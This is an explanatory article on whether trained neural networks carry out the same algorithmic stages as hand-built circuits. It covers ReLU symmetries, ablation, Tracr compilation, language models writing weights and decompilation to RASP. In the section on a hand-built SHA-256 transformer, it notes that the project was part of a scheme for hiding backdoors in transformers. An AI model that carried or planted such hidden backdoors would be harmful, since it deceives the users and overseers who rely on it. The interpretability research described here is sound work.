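# Same Function, Different Wiring: Comparing Trained Neural Networks with Hand-Built Circuits

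## What a computational stage is, and how its role differs from its wiring

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts. The network takes in numbers, each part combines some numbers into a new one, and the final numbers give the answer, such as a class label or a prediction of the next word. What the network computes depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between parts. Usually, training adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives the right answers on example data. But a person who knows an algorithm for the task can also write the weights directly, producing a hand-built circuit in which every step of the algorithm has a known place.

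Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, which requires good guesses about what those algorithms are. A circuit built by hand for the same task is a natural guess, but it is easy to test badly. The trained network may carry out the same steps as the hand-built circuit with its parts arranged differently, and someone who looks only for the hand-built arrangement will miss them. Or it may give the same answers through different steps. To tell these cases apart, we need to define a step without referring to the particular parts that carry it out.

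### Units, layers and attention

The parts are called units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between input and output are hidden layers.

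Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, they keep a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum, with each layer taking its input from the stream and adding its output back in. Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's.

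### Same outputs, same algorithm, same layout

Someone who says two networks do the same thing may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that they give the same outputs. A stronger one is that they run the same algorithm, reaching those outputs through the same intermediate quantities in the same order. The strongest is that they also have the same layout, with those quantities in corresponding units and layers. Evidence for a weaker claim is not yet evidence for a stronger one.

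Networks can produce the same outputs with different layouts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied thirty small recurrent networks, which go through a sequence one element at a time and carry a state forward. The task was to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all thirty networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried the running odd-or-even value. They swapped activations between runs and required the output to follow the swap more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that the layouts differ, but it leaves open whether the algorithms do, since every network had some set of units that carried the value.

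Networks that draw a picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour provide a clearer case of different algorithms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw similar-looking pictures of a symmetric skull. Only one of them makes use of the symmetry, which shows plainly in its internal representations. Conventional training usually produced two uncorrelated, though entangled, pathways for the two sides of the face.

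The neuroscientist David Marr drew the best-known distinction of this sort. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level its representations and procedures, and the implementation level their physical realisation, which for a network means weights and units. Marr's example was a cash register, whose problem is arithmetic. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that devices from mechanical ones to silicon circuits can implement the same algorithmic steps. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines it for cognitive science as the realisation of one cognitive kind by more than one relevantly different physical realiser, and traces it to Hilary Putnam's 1967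 argument that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain without sharing a kind of brain state. The physical differences must be relevant ones, so not every apparent case counts. Experimenters once redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see, which looks like one function in two kinds of tissue. Sceptics reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that the rewired cortex had grown some of the features of visual cortex. Perhaps, then, the function had changed somewhat and the two tissues were more alike than they seemed, and both doubts can arise about any pair of networks.

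A trained network poses a further difficulty because nobody wrote its algorithm down. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, the only algorithm we can name is the forward pass, the full sequence of multiplications and additions from input to output. If the forward pass is the algorithm, nearly any change to the weights makes a new one.

Computer scientists have the same trouble comparing ordinary programs. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) argues that checking whether two programs give the same output for every input is too coarse a test, since it would equate a fast method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network with a brute-force search. Requiring identical code is too strict, since even adding a comment changes the code. Doubrovinski proposes a distance between programs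 instead of a yes-or-no answer, but also proves that for any function with infinitely many possible inputs, no computer program can even roughly approximate that distance.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation captures what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm". For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Another divides and keeps the remainder, which does in one step what repeated subtraction does in several. Most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm, but someone whose processor can subtract but not divide has good reason to treat them as different. Blass and colleagues conclude that sameness depends on what one wants the algorithm for. A claim that a trained network runs the hand-built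 algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantities should match and at what level of detail.

### Operator function and operator topology

An operator is one step of a computation, which takes certain quantities as input and produces a new one. Its operator function is the relation between its inputs and its output. Its operator topology is its wiring in a network, meaning the units, connections and layers that carry it out. A functional stage is an operator together with its place in the order of steps. "Operator function" and "operator topology" are working labels, not standard terms in the literature.

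The closest published distinction is between the "what" and the "where" of an explanation, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). The "what" is an algorithm and the "where" is its location in the network. The location consists of a circuit, which is a part of the network's graph of units and connections that links inputs to outputs, and a mapping from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidates in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which had learned the exclusive-or of two bits, and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Two rival algorithms both passed the standard test, each at more than one location. So a function and a topology that fit a network may not be the only ones that fit.

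*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes work that starts from components and looks for their roles from work that starts from roles and looks for the components. Comparison with a hand-built circuit is mostly the second kind, because the algorithm supplies the roles in advance. The review also warns that networks don't divide naturally into units, attention heads or layers. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and a representation may extend over more than one layer. A topology must therefore be allowed to include groups of units, directions (weighted combinations of activations) and stretches of several layers.

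### A network that sorts points into quadrants

Suppose the task is to label points (x, y) of the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate by quadrant. Q1 has x and y both positive, Q2 has x negative and y positive, Q3 has both negative, and Q4 has x positive and y negative. (Leave aside points that lie exactly on an axis.) A hand-built network can do this in two stages. Stage one detects signs, with four units:

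relu(x), relu(−x), relu(y), relu(−y)

Stage two adds up the matching pair for each quadrant:

- Q1 score = relu(x) + relu(y)
- Q2 score = relu(−x) + relu(y)
- Q3 score = relu(−x) + relu(−y)
- Q4 score = relu(x) + relu(−y)

The largest score gives the label. At the point (0.5, −0.25), the four units have activations 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.25, and the scores are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the label is correctly Q4. This method works everywhere because one of relu(x) and relu(−x) always equals the size of x and the other is zero, and the same holds for y. The correct quadrant's score is therefore the size of x plus the size of y, while every other quadrant's score leaves out at least one of them.

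Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, built a closely similar circuit by hand for a larger square. Its first layer has the same four sign detectors, but its second layer also subtracts 1.25 times the activation of each detector that doesn't fit the quadrant. The circuit labelled all 1,000 test points correctly.

The operator function of stage one takes a coordinate and returns two non-negative numbers, one for each sign, and only the number for the coordinate's actual sign is above zero. This definition doesn't include four units or one layer, so we can change the layout and check whether the function remains, as in the four changes below.

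The split network has two copies of the relu(x) unit, each with half the outgoing weight. Together they contribute what the single unit did.

The stretched network has an extra layer after stage one that copies the four activations. Copying through ReLUs is exact, since an activation that is already non-negative passes unchanged. (A transformer would not even need the extra units. In the residual stream a quantity persists until some later layer removes it.)

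The compressed network has only two hidden units, relu(x + 1) and relu(y + 1). Inside the square neither sum is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect and the activations are x + 1 and y + 1. The output weights and biases then produce the linear scores x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y.

The direct network drops the hidden layer and computes those linear scores straight from the input.

| Network | Hidden activations at (0.5, −0.25) | Scores for Q1, Q2, Q3, Q4 | Label |
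|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | Q4 |
| Split | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | Q4 |
| Stretched | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.25 in two layers | 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.75 | Q4 |
| Compressed | 1.5, 0.75 | 0.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.75 | Q4 |
| Direct | none | 0.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.75 | Q4 |

The labels agree over the whole square because the original and linear scores rank the quadrants the same way. Since relu(z) = (z + |z|)/2, each original score is half the corresponding linear score plus (|x| + |y|)/2. The added term is the same for all four quadrants, so it cannot change which one scores highest. At the example point, the linear Q1 score is 0.25 and the added term is 0.375, so the original Q1 score is 0.25/2 + 0.375 = 0.5.

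Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use this decomposition of a ReLU unit into an absolute-value part and a linear part to work out when two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. In the quadrant network, the absolute-value parts cancel when we compare the scores, so the ReLUs change the scores but never which score is highest. The fact that a network has learned to label the quadrants correctly therefore doesn't by itself give us reason to expect a sign-detecting stage in it. Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on whether we count the labels or the scores as the output, since the compressed and direct networks match the original's labels but not its scores.

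### Changes of layout that never matter

Some changes to the weights and biases of any ReLU network leave its function unchanged. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, state the two basic ones. Permutation reorders the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases. Scaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by some number c > 0 and its outgoing weights by 1/c. Scaling works because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) when c is positive, so the change in the outgoing weights cancels the change in activation. With c = 2, the activation of the quadrant network's relu(x) unit at the example point rises from 0.5 to 1, its outgoing weights are halved, and all four scores stay the same. A negative c would change the function, because it would turn a detector of positive x into a detector of negative x.

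The four sign detectors can thus be put in any of 24 orders, and each can have any positive scale. Permutation works with any nonlinear function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that scaling fails for other common ones, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer's whole residual stream could also be rotated, along with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so none of the stream's individual coordinates is special.

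Some weight settings allow further changes that leave the network's function the same. Grigsby and colleagues list several sources of this freedom, including a unit that never becomes active, whose incoming weights can be changed slightly without effect, and a pair of connected units that are never active together. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that such hidden symmetries become more likely as networks get deeper, and less likely as width and input dimension grow together.

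A comparison that pairs the third unit of one network with the third unit of another, or reads meaning into the raw size of an activation, therefore depends on arbitrary features of the networks. Even measures that ignore the order of units can mislead. Theiss and colleagues took small networks that solve exclusive-or and tabulated how similar each network's hidden activations were for each pair of inputs. Two networks with exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables.

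These changes preserve the function but can affect other properties of the network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, can have the same input-output mapping but differ in their sensitivity to noise. With scaling, for example, if a small random error gets into a unit's activation, the outgoing weights pass on only 1/c of it, so a unit with a large c is better protected.

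### Switching units off and swapping their values

Researchers intervene on a unit to learn how it affects the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or another fixed value. Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different input.

Ablation can mislead, as the quadrant networks show at the point (0.5, −0.25). In the original network, zeroing relu(x) leaves Q3 and Q4 tied at 0.25, which is reasonable when the evidence about the sign of x has been removed. In the split network, zeroing one of the two copies doesn't change the label at this point, because Q4 still wins with 0.5. A researcher who tested units one at a time might conclude that neither copy matters. In the compressed network, zeroing the unit for x makes Q3 win outright. That unit outputs zero when x = −1, so a zero there indicates a negative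 x rather than an absence of evidence.

Another problem is that zeroing one copy leaves the split network in a state that no input could produce, with one copy at 0.5 and the other at zero. Bleher objects to plain zeroing for this reason, because it may disturb a pattern of activity that only works as a whole, and proposes gradually changing the input until the chosen units reach zero by themselves.

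Patching avoids some of this by using values that really occur. If we run the original network on (0.5, −0.25) and replace only the pair relu(x), relu(−x) with its values from the input (−0.5, 0.5), the label changes to Q3, which is correct for a point with both coordinates negative. Interchange interventions use swaps like this to test a whole proposed algorithm.

### Where the sign-detecting stage survives

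The split and stretched networks still have the stage, and only their topology has changed. In the split network the positive part of x is a sum over two units, and in the stretched network it is present in two successive layers. In both, it depends on x as before and feeds the same scores.

The direct network has no sign-detecting stage, because nothing lies between its input and its scores. It does detect signs in a sense, as it must to label inputs correctly, because comparing x + y with −x + y amounts to checking whether x is positive. But that happens in the final comparison, which all five networks have. If the final comparison counted as the sign-detecting stage, the original network would have the stage twice.

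It is harder to say whether the compressed network has the stage. In favour, its first unit is above 1 exactly when x is positive, and the scores depend on x only through that unit. Patching in the unit's value from an input with x = −0.5 also switches the label to Q3, just as in the original. Against this, the unit's activation is only x plus a constant, so it doesn't separate positive from negative, and its ReLU never has any effect inside the square. The patching result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing the input x itself has the same effect in the direct network, which has no such stage.

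The disagreement is over what a stage has to do. If it only has to carry information from which the sign could be read, the compressed network has the stage, but so does the bare input, and the claim is too weak to be interesting. If it has to produce the separated quantities named in the hand-built algorithm, the compressed network lacks it. The stricter reading better fits the definition of an operator, since an operator outputs a new quantity. But Blass and colleagues' point about purpose still applies. The sign-detecting description works well for predicting how the compressed network's label responds to patched values, and it fails only when someone zeroes a unit or looks at the scores.

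Even the stricter reading depends on a choice of variables. Bleher points out that a person has to decide that the signs of x and y are the relevant features. Given that decision, relu(x) detects one feature cleanly and relu(x + y) responds to a mixture of two. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and keep the same weights, relu(x + y) detects one feature cleanly and relu(x) responds to the mixture.

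## How circuits are built by hand

The quadrant network has so few weights that a person can choose them on paper. For longer algorithms, people compile a program into weights or assemble the weights from small reusable parts. Since November 2026, they have also asked a language model to write the weights.

### Compiling a program

Besides attention heads, a transformer contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small stacks of units like the quadrant network that calculate within one position in the text. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language designed around these components. Every variable in RASP holds one value per position. Two variables come ready-made: tokens, which holds the input text, and indices, which holds the position numbers. A program builds the rest from three operations:

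- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, such as doubling every index. This is a job for an MLP.
- Select compares two variables across all pairs of positions and records which pairs meet a condition, as an attention head does when it determines where to take information from.
- Aggregate gives each position the average of some variable over the positions selected for it, as a head does when it moves the information.

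More exactly, select(keys, queries, condition) produces a table S. The entry S(q, k) is 1 if the key at position k and the query at position q meet the condition, and 0 otherwise. Then aggregate(S, v) gives position q the value

Σₖ S(q, k)·v(k) / Σₖ S(q, k)

Two lines make a program that continues a repeated pattern:

previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices, key = query − 1), tokens)

prediction = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, key = query), tokens)

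The first line stores at each position the token just before it. The second finds a position whose stored token equals the current token, and returns the token at that position. Here is the program on the string A B C A B, if each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in most language models:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
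| Previous token | none | A | B | C | A |
| Matching position | none | none | none | 2 | 3 |
| Prediction | none | none | none | B | C |

At position 5 the current token is B. Position 3 has B stored as its previous token, so the program returns the token at position 3, which is C, and the string becomes A B C A B C. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism induction and have found heads that carry it out in trained language models. The averaging matters when a token has been followed by different tokens. In A B A C A, the last A matches positions 2 and 4, so the prediction is half B and half C.

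RASP was only a language, with no way to turn a program into an actual network, until Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind supplied a compiler in *Tracr* (2023). The compiler works out which variables each operation needs and which values each variable can take. It then gives every variable its own subspace, a block of dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. A variable with a fixed list of values gets one dimension per value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension. For strings of five letters from A, B and C, the copying program needs fourteen dimensions, plus a few auxiliary ones: three for tokens, five for indices, three for previous and three for prediction.

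Each operation gets its own component. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table for one-hot variables, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes one attention head. In the copying program, the first head compares the `indices` blocks of two positions. Its weights produce a score of, say, 100 when the key's index is one less than the query's, and 0 otherwise. Attention turns scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so each position that doesn't match gets a share of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The head then copies the `tokens` block of the matching position into the `previous` block of the current position. The second head compares `previous` with `tokens` and copies `tokens` into `prediction`. When nothing matches, a head attends to an extra marker at the start of the text and copies nothing.

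Finally, the compiler puts each component in a later layer than the components it depends on. The second head uses the first head's output, so the copying program requires two attention layers. The program doesn't use the MLPs in those layers, so their weights are all zero.

Compiled models give researchers test cases with known answers. Researchers can also replace part of a trained model with a compiled component meant to match it, and see whether the model still works. But *Tracr* lists limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. Newer compilers include transformer-vm, which *Sketchpad* (2026) dates to March 2026.

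### Setting the weights directly

The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes a far bigger program, SHA-256, which is a standard cryptographic hash that turns any message into a 256-bit fingerprint. The author wanted a transformer that computes this hash as one part of a scheme for hiding backdoors in transformers. The author had already written SHA-256 in RASP, but Tracr accepts only a restricted form of the language, so the code needed reworking. Even then, on inputs longer than about 400 tokens, Tracr's networks became so numerically unstable that ones and zeros were indistinguishable. This was a worse problem because SHA-256 works on chunks of 512 bits.

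So the author built the transformer as a simple computer, following an earlier hand-built network by Ben Newhouse that does long addition. Each variable is a register, a single dimension of the residual stream that holds a 0 or a 1 at every position. The basic logic gates need one ReLU each:

- a AND b = relu(a + b − 1)
- NOT a = relu(1 − a)
- a NOR b = relu(1 − a − b)

Attention layers shift bits along the sequence. At the end of the sequence, a head has no neighbour to copy from and repeats the last symbol, so shifting "cafebeef" to the left gives "afebeeff". For bits, ANDing the result with a constant register that has a 0 at the edge fixes this.

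Even erasing a value takes a layer, because a transformer's components can only add to the residual stream. To clear a register that holds r, an MLP multiplies r by 100, then by −0.01, and adds the resulting −r to the stream.

Adding two 32-bit numbers means computing the sum bits and the carry bits, then shifting the carries one place and adding them to the sum, which can produce new carries. An ordinary program would stop when no carries were left. This transformer has no "if" statements, so it always repeats the step 32 times, usually adding only zeros.

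To keep track of the registers, the author ended up writing a small programming language and a compiler for it, and SHA-256 came to 26,000 lines of Python. Each register has 512 places, but most variables need only 32, and the other 480 hold junk. The finished network gives the correct hash for "hello world", the only full test in the post. The author describes the network as just the first version that worked.

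### Having a language model write the weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read, repair and write the weights of much smaller networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines weight-space programming as using a general-purpose language model to do this, guided by a plain-language description, without an optimiser or gradient descent. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts it with older methods in which one network learns by gradient descent to output the weights of another. By the end of November, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) had applied the method to a real tractor.

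Given the rules and source code of three simple arcade games, but no data or trial runs, Astra wrote networks that outscored ones trained for 100 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. On Breakout, Astra's network scored 517.4 and the PPO network scored 15.8. After 500 million steps, PPO led by 88.9 to 53.1 on Seaquest and by 55.2 to 53.2 on Asterix, but still scored only 25.3 on Breakout. Astra also wrote a network for Go on a 9×9 board, which beat two small PPO networks although Astra had never seen it play. After 50 batches of practice games, another version beat an equal-sized network that had trained on 20 million games.

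In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) points out that most of these tests had one to four attempts, no stated grading rules and no controls. Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks for Atari games, the standard control tasks in the Gymnasium library, and 9×9 Go. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and checked Claude's code for forbidden test runs. The tests of reading also included untrained networks and copies of trained networks with their hidden units shuffled. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. The shuffled copies were a weak control, because Claude reads weights by rows and columns, and shuffling doesn't change the set of values in each input row and output column.

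For the control tasks, Claude received each task's source code and a network full of zeros, and had to fill in the weights in one reply. One task, CartPole, is to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Claude's solution computes a single weighted sum,

s = 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle and the dotted symbols are their rates of change. The sign of s determines which way to push. The network has 4,610 weights and biases, of which six are not zero, and all three attempts got the maximum score of 500. Control engineers know this solution as a linear-quadratic regulator.

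Claude also based its MountainCar and LunarLander networks on known controllers. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and Claude's networks push in whichever direction the car is already moving. For LunarLander, Claude rebuilt from memory the hand-written landing rule included in Gymnasium. Claude had no good formula for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the player must swing upwards. Its two finished Acrobot networks scored −172.8 and −283.5, while PPO scored −90.8 after only 100,000 steps.

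Repairs followed the same pattern. Kundu gave Claude a trained MountainCar network that always pushed right and never reached the flag. In all five attempts, Claude turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of motion, tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so even a velocity of 0.005 gives 0.9999. With this detector wired to the output, the car reached the flag in at least 99.9% of episodes. Four of the five edits switched the trained units off, and the other left them running but made the detector far outweigh them. All five edits, and five similar ones for LunarLander, replaced the trained circuit with a hand-built one rather than repairing it.

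In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. Kundu's results fit that view for controllers with a published formula, but recall doesn't explain all the results. When Claude could watch up to 25 batches of trial episodes, its LunarLander network agreed with Gymnasium's rule only 67% of the time, down from 90%, and scored higher than the rule, 277.4 to 256.6.

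Building the Go network also required more than recall. It has 243 inputs (three for each of the 81 points), six hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and 82 outputs, or about 1.48 million weights. Claude set these weights without ever running the network. The finished network won 93.8% and 87.5% of its games against two small PPO networks, and 85.2% against a PPO network of its own size. These opponents were weak. The equal-sized one had trained on 0.71 million games, compared with 20 million for its counterpart in the MIT study, and it lost 42% of its games to a simple bot that captures when it can and otherwise plays almost at random.

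The Go network is a program that runs layer by layer. Early layers pass the positions of both players' stones forward unchanged, together with a running score for each of the 81 points. A ReLU would turn a negative score into zero, so Claude added 100 or 200 to every score, much as the compressed quadrant network used x + 1. Each layer then adds bonuses to the scores from units with exact thresholds. One such unit outputs 1 when a neighbouring enemy chain has exactly one liberty (an adjacent empty point) left, so a move there would capture the chain.

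*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used an unpublished game to test the role of recall. The strongest language models could still write networks that played new levels. On those levels, the written networks did better than networks of the same architecture trained on the levels the language models had seen, because the language models also had the game's rules. The study suggests that a language model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) supports this, finding that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights. *WeightBench* (2026) also found that models could write control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to patch existing ones cleanly.

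Two edits to the same existing network succeeded in quite different ways. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space, so its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems is only about 7%. Astra traced the repetition to a single direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. Subtracting that direction raised accuracy to 48.1%. Claude reached 58.1% by changing only the output end of the model. Claude scaled down the scores of all tokens, which makes the choice of the next token more random, then lowered the scores for "Wait" and raised the score for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Kundu found that the scaling alone produced about a third of the gain.

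### The habits of hand-built layouts

Hand-built networks resemble one another, whether a person or a program wrote them. They store each variable in one place, such as a subspace in Tracr, a register in the SHA transformer or a block of units in the Go network. They also have little redundancy. Removing the first head of the copying program leaves the previous block empty, so nothing matches and the program makes no prediction.

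Most weights in a hand-built circuit are exactly zero. In the different versions of Claude's Go network, only 1.1% to 2.0% of the weights do anything. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* rebuilt 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks, and found that 99% of the parameters were zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Training, which adjusts weights in many small steps, would rarely land on such values.

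These habits make a network easier to write and check, but the algorithm can survive without them, as the sign-detecting stage did in the split quadrant network. (Researchers have also compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions.)

Anyone who expects a trained network to be laid out as neatly as a hand-built circuit can miss parts of it. Kundu trained small transformers on text and asked Claude to use only the weights to find the heads that carry out the two steps of induction. The network trained on Python code had two heads that attend to the previous token, one in the first layer and a stronger one in the third. Claude never found the stronger one because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer, where a compiler would put them.

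### What a construction proves

A working hand-built network proves that some setting of the weights makes this architecture, at this size, carry out the algorithm. It also puts an upper limit on the minimum size required. The proof has to hold in the arithmetic that computers actually use, as the SHA project showed when Tracr's networks failed on long inputs.

Training may not find that setting. In Kundu's MountainCar experiment, PPO never reached the flag in up to 5 million steps, even though Claude's best network, with the same architecture, reached it in all 100 test episodes. The architecture was sufficient, but every step gets the same penalty until the car first reaches the flag, so a learner that never gets there by chance has nothing to learn from. The SHA transformer's author considers SHA-256 close to impossible to learn by gradient descent. The networks in *Compiling Known Rules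 into Compact Neural Agents* also failed when trained from scratch. When training started from the written weights instead, a single standard PPO update eliminated most of the network's success.

In other cases, training does arrive at something close to a hand-built algorithm, and researchers have recovered short programs from some trained transformers. But a good score isn't enough to tell whether this has happened. PPO eventually reached 500 on CartPole, the same score as Claude's network with six non-zero numbers. The trained network might compute the same weighted sum, spread over its 128 hidden units, or it might follow another rule that also keeps the pole up.

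## Where training finds the hand-built stages

One way to learn which algorithm a trained network runs is to turn its weights into a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small transformers trained in the standard way on tasks such as sorting and counting. Many yielded programs a few lines long, close to what a person would write, but others that did their tasks perfectly yielded no readable program.

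### Turning weights back into a program

The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP with the same selecting, aggregating and elementwise operations. D-RASP uses graded selection, as a real attention head does, instead of RASP's yes-or-no selection. This makes it possible to rewrite a transformer as a program without changing what it computes.

The rewriting is mostly a matter of multiplying out. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position i is

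xᵢ = Etᵢ + Ppᵢ

where tᵢ and pᵢ are one-hot codes for the token and the position number, and E and P are learned matrices that translate them into the stream. An attention head scores a query position i against a key position j by computing xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, where Q and K are the head's own learned matrices. Substituting for x gives four terms:

tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ

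Since the codes are one-hot, each matrix in brackets is a lookup table. In the first, the entry in row 9 and column 10 measures how strongly token 9 attends to token 10. The tables have one row per token or position, however many dimensions the stream has, and rotating the stream doesn't change them. So this step already removes some of the arbitrary features of the layout. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for each path by which information can reach them. The MLPs stay as they are.

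Layer normalisation prevents the terms from separating. Before each component, a transformer built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the entries at once. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with a learned constant. The rewriting is exact only for a network in which this replacement makes no difference; for a real network it is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one.

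Even an exact program is usually too long to read, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string becomes a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer network for the same task becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

Most of those lines don't matter. To find the ones that do, the researchers put a gate on every connection. A closed gate blocks the information and sends a learned constant instead, which disrupts the network less than the plain zeroing that caused trouble in the quadrant networks. An optimiser then adjusts the gates and constants together to close as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. The pruning starts with coarse groups of connections, so the researchers don't have to write out all 16 million lines. On the task of finding the most frequent letter,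 the one-layer and four-layer networks both shrink to equivalent three-line programs, which count each letter and output the one with the highest count.

The last step is to replace the remaining tables and MLPs, where possible, with standard library operations such as "key equals query". This works for 34% of the selection tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the others from plots of what they do.

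Decompilation counts as a success if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of test inputs. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold by common sense. A program that corrects the network's mistakes scores lower, because its predictions are compared with the network's and not with the right answers. Since the program consists of surviving parts of the network's own computation, a match is better evidence of how the network works than agreement with a program that someone wrote separately. But the method also fits the constants, and sometimes new MLPs, to reproduce the network's output, so the program is not purely an observation of the network. The library step lowered one program's match from 92% to 80% and another's from 94% to 86%, although the average over all the decompiled networks stayed at 95%.

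### Which networks yielded programs

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. The test lengths matter because of a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. If the conjecture holds because the networks run such programs, the networks that generalise should be the ones that can be decompiled.

| Tasks | Generalised | Decompiled, of those | Did not generalise | Decompiled, of those |
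|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic tasks in the second column include sorting, counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent letter and several kinds of copying. The three failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even). A formal language is a set of strings that follow some rule. In the formal-language tasks, the network had to list every symbol that could legally come next.

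The pattern fits the conjecture, but the failures are less informative than they look. Even at the lengths they trained on, the addition network got only 50% of answers right and the parity network got 94%. A network that hasn't learned a task is unlikely to contain a neat program for it. The successes are also selected, because the researchers tried many sizes and training settings for each task and used the network that generalised best.

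They then trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks with the same architecture and settings but different random starting weights:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct circuits | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
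| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The ten networks for finding the most frequent letter are some of the clearest evidence that networks can share operators and differ in topology. After pruning, they had seven different circuits, but all ten gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation. The sorting networks had one circuit but two programs, presumably because the operations inside the circuit differed.

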